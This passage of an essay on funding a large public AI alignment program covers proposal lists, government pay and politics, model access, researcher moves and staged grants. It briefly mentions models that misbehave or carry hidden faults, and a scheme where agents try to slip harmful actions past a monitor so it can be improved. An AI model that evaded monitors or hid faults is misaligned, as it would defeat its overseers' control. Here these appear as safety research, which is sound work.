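- **Computing for outside researchers:** about $100 million a year.
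- **Residence permits for foreign researchers:** $100 million in all, for 100 people.

Nearly all of this money would go to 250 people, at an average of $28 million each. Paying them this much would use up the budget, but the list's author doubts that the best employees care much about money or that people who like building capabilities would be good at safety. A government also has no reason to buy residence permits that it can issue itself.

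The list also includes paying AI models to report their own or other models' misbehavior. This could use almost unlimited money, but researchers have tried it only in a few small experiments. Another list, for a funder with a government's powers, proposes a rent-free town for alignment researchers and a network of universities, both of which would take years to build. Its cheapest idea, an office that checks researchers' informal mathematical results and formalizes them, looks better. AI systems can now do much of that work, so the office could start within months, but it would use a negligible share of a $10 billion budget.

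*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* gives the most practical list of projects. It proposes using AI agents on a large scale to build monitors that catch misbehaving models, search models for hidden faults, and write realistic tests. A computer can score much of this work. In monitoring, for example, one group of agents tries to get harmful actions past a monitor while another improves the monitor, and the two could generate millions of practice cases. The author works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior and is developing a product based on monitoring, so Apollo has a commercial interest in the idea. Still, the reasoning fits the evidence that agents do best on problems with quick feedback.

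The same author calls automated conceptual research "the holy grail" but expects many grants for it to fail early, because current models' ideas are poor and hard to grade. So a program could soon spend hundreds of millions of dollars on monitoring and testing. If the first projects worked, it could perhaps spend a few billion, but nobody has described a comparable use for $100 billion.

*Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals* argues that if AI alignment research suddenly received a large appropriation, the field would run out of finished proposals before it ran out of money. Officials would then fund whatever polished plans reached them, including many with little connection to the problem. The essay recommends writing detailed proposals now and naming people who could start within weeks. This would be an inexpensive precaution, but its expectation that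 talent will arrive with the money is too optimistic, because the field has too few experienced leaders to name in the proposals.

### Problems specific to public money

Governments can pay above their normal scales, but only to a limit. *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, offers £145,000 at the top technical level, nearly half of it a special allowance on top of a base salary of £74,605. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to do what some call a "tour of duty". But the institute has only about 100 employees, and a program that needs 1,000 researchers can't count on finding ten times as many people willing to give up that much money.

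The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an even smaller budget of $10 million a year, which pays for 25 people at $400,000 each. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to authorize $20 million. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

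The center also shows how exposed a government research body is to politics. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials hired and fired its director within days in April, the next director resigned after a few months, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that companies dislike, which would be especially harmful in a program whose main product is an honest account of what works.

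A change in government policy can also redirect researchers who keep their jobs. The Alan Turing Institute was founded to work on health and the environment as well as security, but the British minister Peter Kyle told it to concentrate on defense, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*.

Yearly budgets add uncertainty even for projects with strong political backing. The Genesis Mission, the American program for AI in science, has the president's support and a director who calls it "a decade-long endeavor". Yet both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). A Senate draft would provide up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

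In late November the department was still running on the previous year's budget, under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. If Congress passed a tenfold increase in alignment funding that day and required the program to commit the money within the fiscal year, managers would have 42 weeks to do so. They would probably make large grants to organizations they already knew.

Some people in the field would prefer no public money. They argue that politicians can't judge alignment research and will defer to whatever most researchers think. At $100 billion a year, people whose projects are about alignment only in name could soon make up more than 90% of the field, and then decide who gets the next grants. Cancer research came through a large increase in funding because clinical trials eventually show which ideas work, but alignment has no such test.

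Defenders of public funding reply that machine learning grew very large with a lot of public money and still advanced quickly, and that private grantmakers also rely on superficial signs of quality. This reply is convincing for experiments whose results other teams can check, but weak for theory about systems that don't exist yet. A program that grew too fast might well fund mostly experiments that can be checked, because they are easier to defend.

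### Access to models and adoption by companies

The British institute gets to test several frontier models before their release, but companies don't tell its researchers how the models were trained. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that work needing full-scale training or complete access to the best models' internals is easiest within a company. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the important safety research was of this kind, but he now considers that a mistake. In his view, companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, and outside groups could try the others.

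Companies can be generous when a government program suits them. Wilkinson reports that they have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help. They might be less willing to help a program meant to find faults in their products, so a government should settle the terms of access before it hires hundreds of people whose work depends on that access.

The program would also need companies to use its results. Irving gives the encouraging example of AI control, which means limiting the damage that a misaligned model can do. No developer had such safeguards when the British institute began studying them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. The institute may not have caused the change, since researchers at the companies and elsewhere were working on the same problem.

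Whether companies adopt a method will depend heavily on what it costs to run. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. At that rate, a method that added 1% to its computing bill would cost about $180 million a year, and one that added 10% would cost about $1.8 billion, more than the smallest program's budget. A government could subsidize cheap methods, but it would probably have to require expensive ones by law. Such a law would at least impose the cost on every competitor in the country. Researchers could help by reporting what each method costs to run along with how well it works.

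### Would it take researchers away from the labs?

If the best safety researchers left frontier labs to join a public program, the companies training the most powerful models would have fewer people watching for danger. The loss would be small if the program recruited widely. For example, if it hired 1,000 people, 200 of them from labs' safety teams, and the labs replaced half of those 200, the total number of safety researchers would still rise by 900.

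A larger program would draw more researchers from the labs because it would pay more. At $400,000 per researcher, few people would leave a lab for the money. At $10 billion a year with an elasticity of 1, the program would pay $1.3 million, about what Anthropic spends per employee, and would compete directly with the labs. Irving's point about narrow strategies suggests that this hiring could still add new research, because a researcher who moves may begin work that no lab would have paid for. But it wouldn't replace work that only insiders can do, such as checking a new model during its training. The program could fund some of the people who do that work while they stay at the labs, or hire them for a year and let them return.

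### Would the results speed up capabilities?

Training on human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A public program might likewise publish methods that companies use to build more powerful systems sooner. Some opponents of public funding think this alone would make a large program harmful.

The program's net effect depends on whether it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away, and the program doubles the speed of alignment research while making capabilities research 5% faster. The systems then arrive in about 9.5 years, but by then alignment researchers have done work that would have taken 19 years at the old pace. Without the program, they would have done ten years' work. If an extra $1 billion made alignment research only 16% faster, a 16% speedup in capabilities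 research would cancel the benefit.

Spending $1 billion seems unlikely to produce a gain that large, since Anthropic alone was spending about $24 billion a year on staff and computing in early 2026. But one idea can be worth far more than it cost to find, so comparing budgets is only partly reassuring.

The objection is weak for monitors and tests, which mostly show what a model is doing. It is much stronger for new training methods and for AI agents that can do conceptual research, because those agents could work on capabilities too. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* concedes this but expects AI companies to build such agents anyway and some of the gains to be specific to safety. The proposed safeguard is to be careful about publishing and to stop any project that helps capabilities more than alignment.

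But a method kept secret by one company can't make its rivals' models safer. A sensible compromise would be to publish tests and monitors by default, but review new training methods before publishing them. The objection is strongest against plans like Hammond's, which would use the program's money to train models more powerful than any company's.

### How to let a program grow

The three budgets could be stages of one program. If spending grew by 58% a year, as Apollo's contractor workforce did in the 1960s, a $1 billion program would reach $10 billion in about five years and $100 billion in ten. At 12% a year, the rate at which the NIH's budget grew when it doubled, reaching $10 billion would take 20 years. Starting at $1 billion and growing quickly therefore seems better than starting at $10 billion, unless the government thinks it has only two or three years to do the research.

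Individual projects could also grow in stages. Under the proposal for $100 million grants, a team first gets about $5 million for a year, with $2 million for salaries and overhead and $3 million for computing. The team and the funder agree in advance on what result would justify more money, such as a chart showing that safety improves as spending rises. If the team succeeds, it gets $14 million. If the improvement continues, it then gets $108 million, including $100 million to run its AI agents.

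If 20 teams got the first grant, eight the second and three the third, the total would be $536 million. Giving all 20 teams all three grants would cost $2.54 billion. By staging its grants, a $1 billion program can therefore try many approaches and still give a few of them a lot of computing. Variety matters because, as Irving says of his own plans, no single bet is "all that likely to work".

The proposal's weakness is that it ties funding to a chart, and a team that gets $108 million for raising a number will find ways to raise it. This was one commenter's main concern. The proposal's author had anticipated the problem and argued that if every measure can be gamed, the funder has learned that it should probably stop. But the funder learns this only if it notices the gaming, so someone other than the team should write the tests that decide the larger grants, and the team shouldn't see them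 beforehand.

Theoretical work needs different funding terms because it may produce no measurable results for years. The program could hire theorists for five to seven years and judge them at the end, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with biologists. These appointments would require funding that lasts longer than one annual budget. Congress can make funds available for several years at a time. If the program had three years of funding available, managers could stop a bad project without having to spend the savings before the fiscal year ends in September.

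Training should come early. If the $1 billion program trained 330 fellows a year and half of them stayed, after four years it would have about 660 people with some experience, roughly the number of mentors the $10 billion program needs. Many of them wouldn't be ready to lead others, which is a reason to spend more than 5% of the budget on training in the first two years, when there are too few people to hire anyway.
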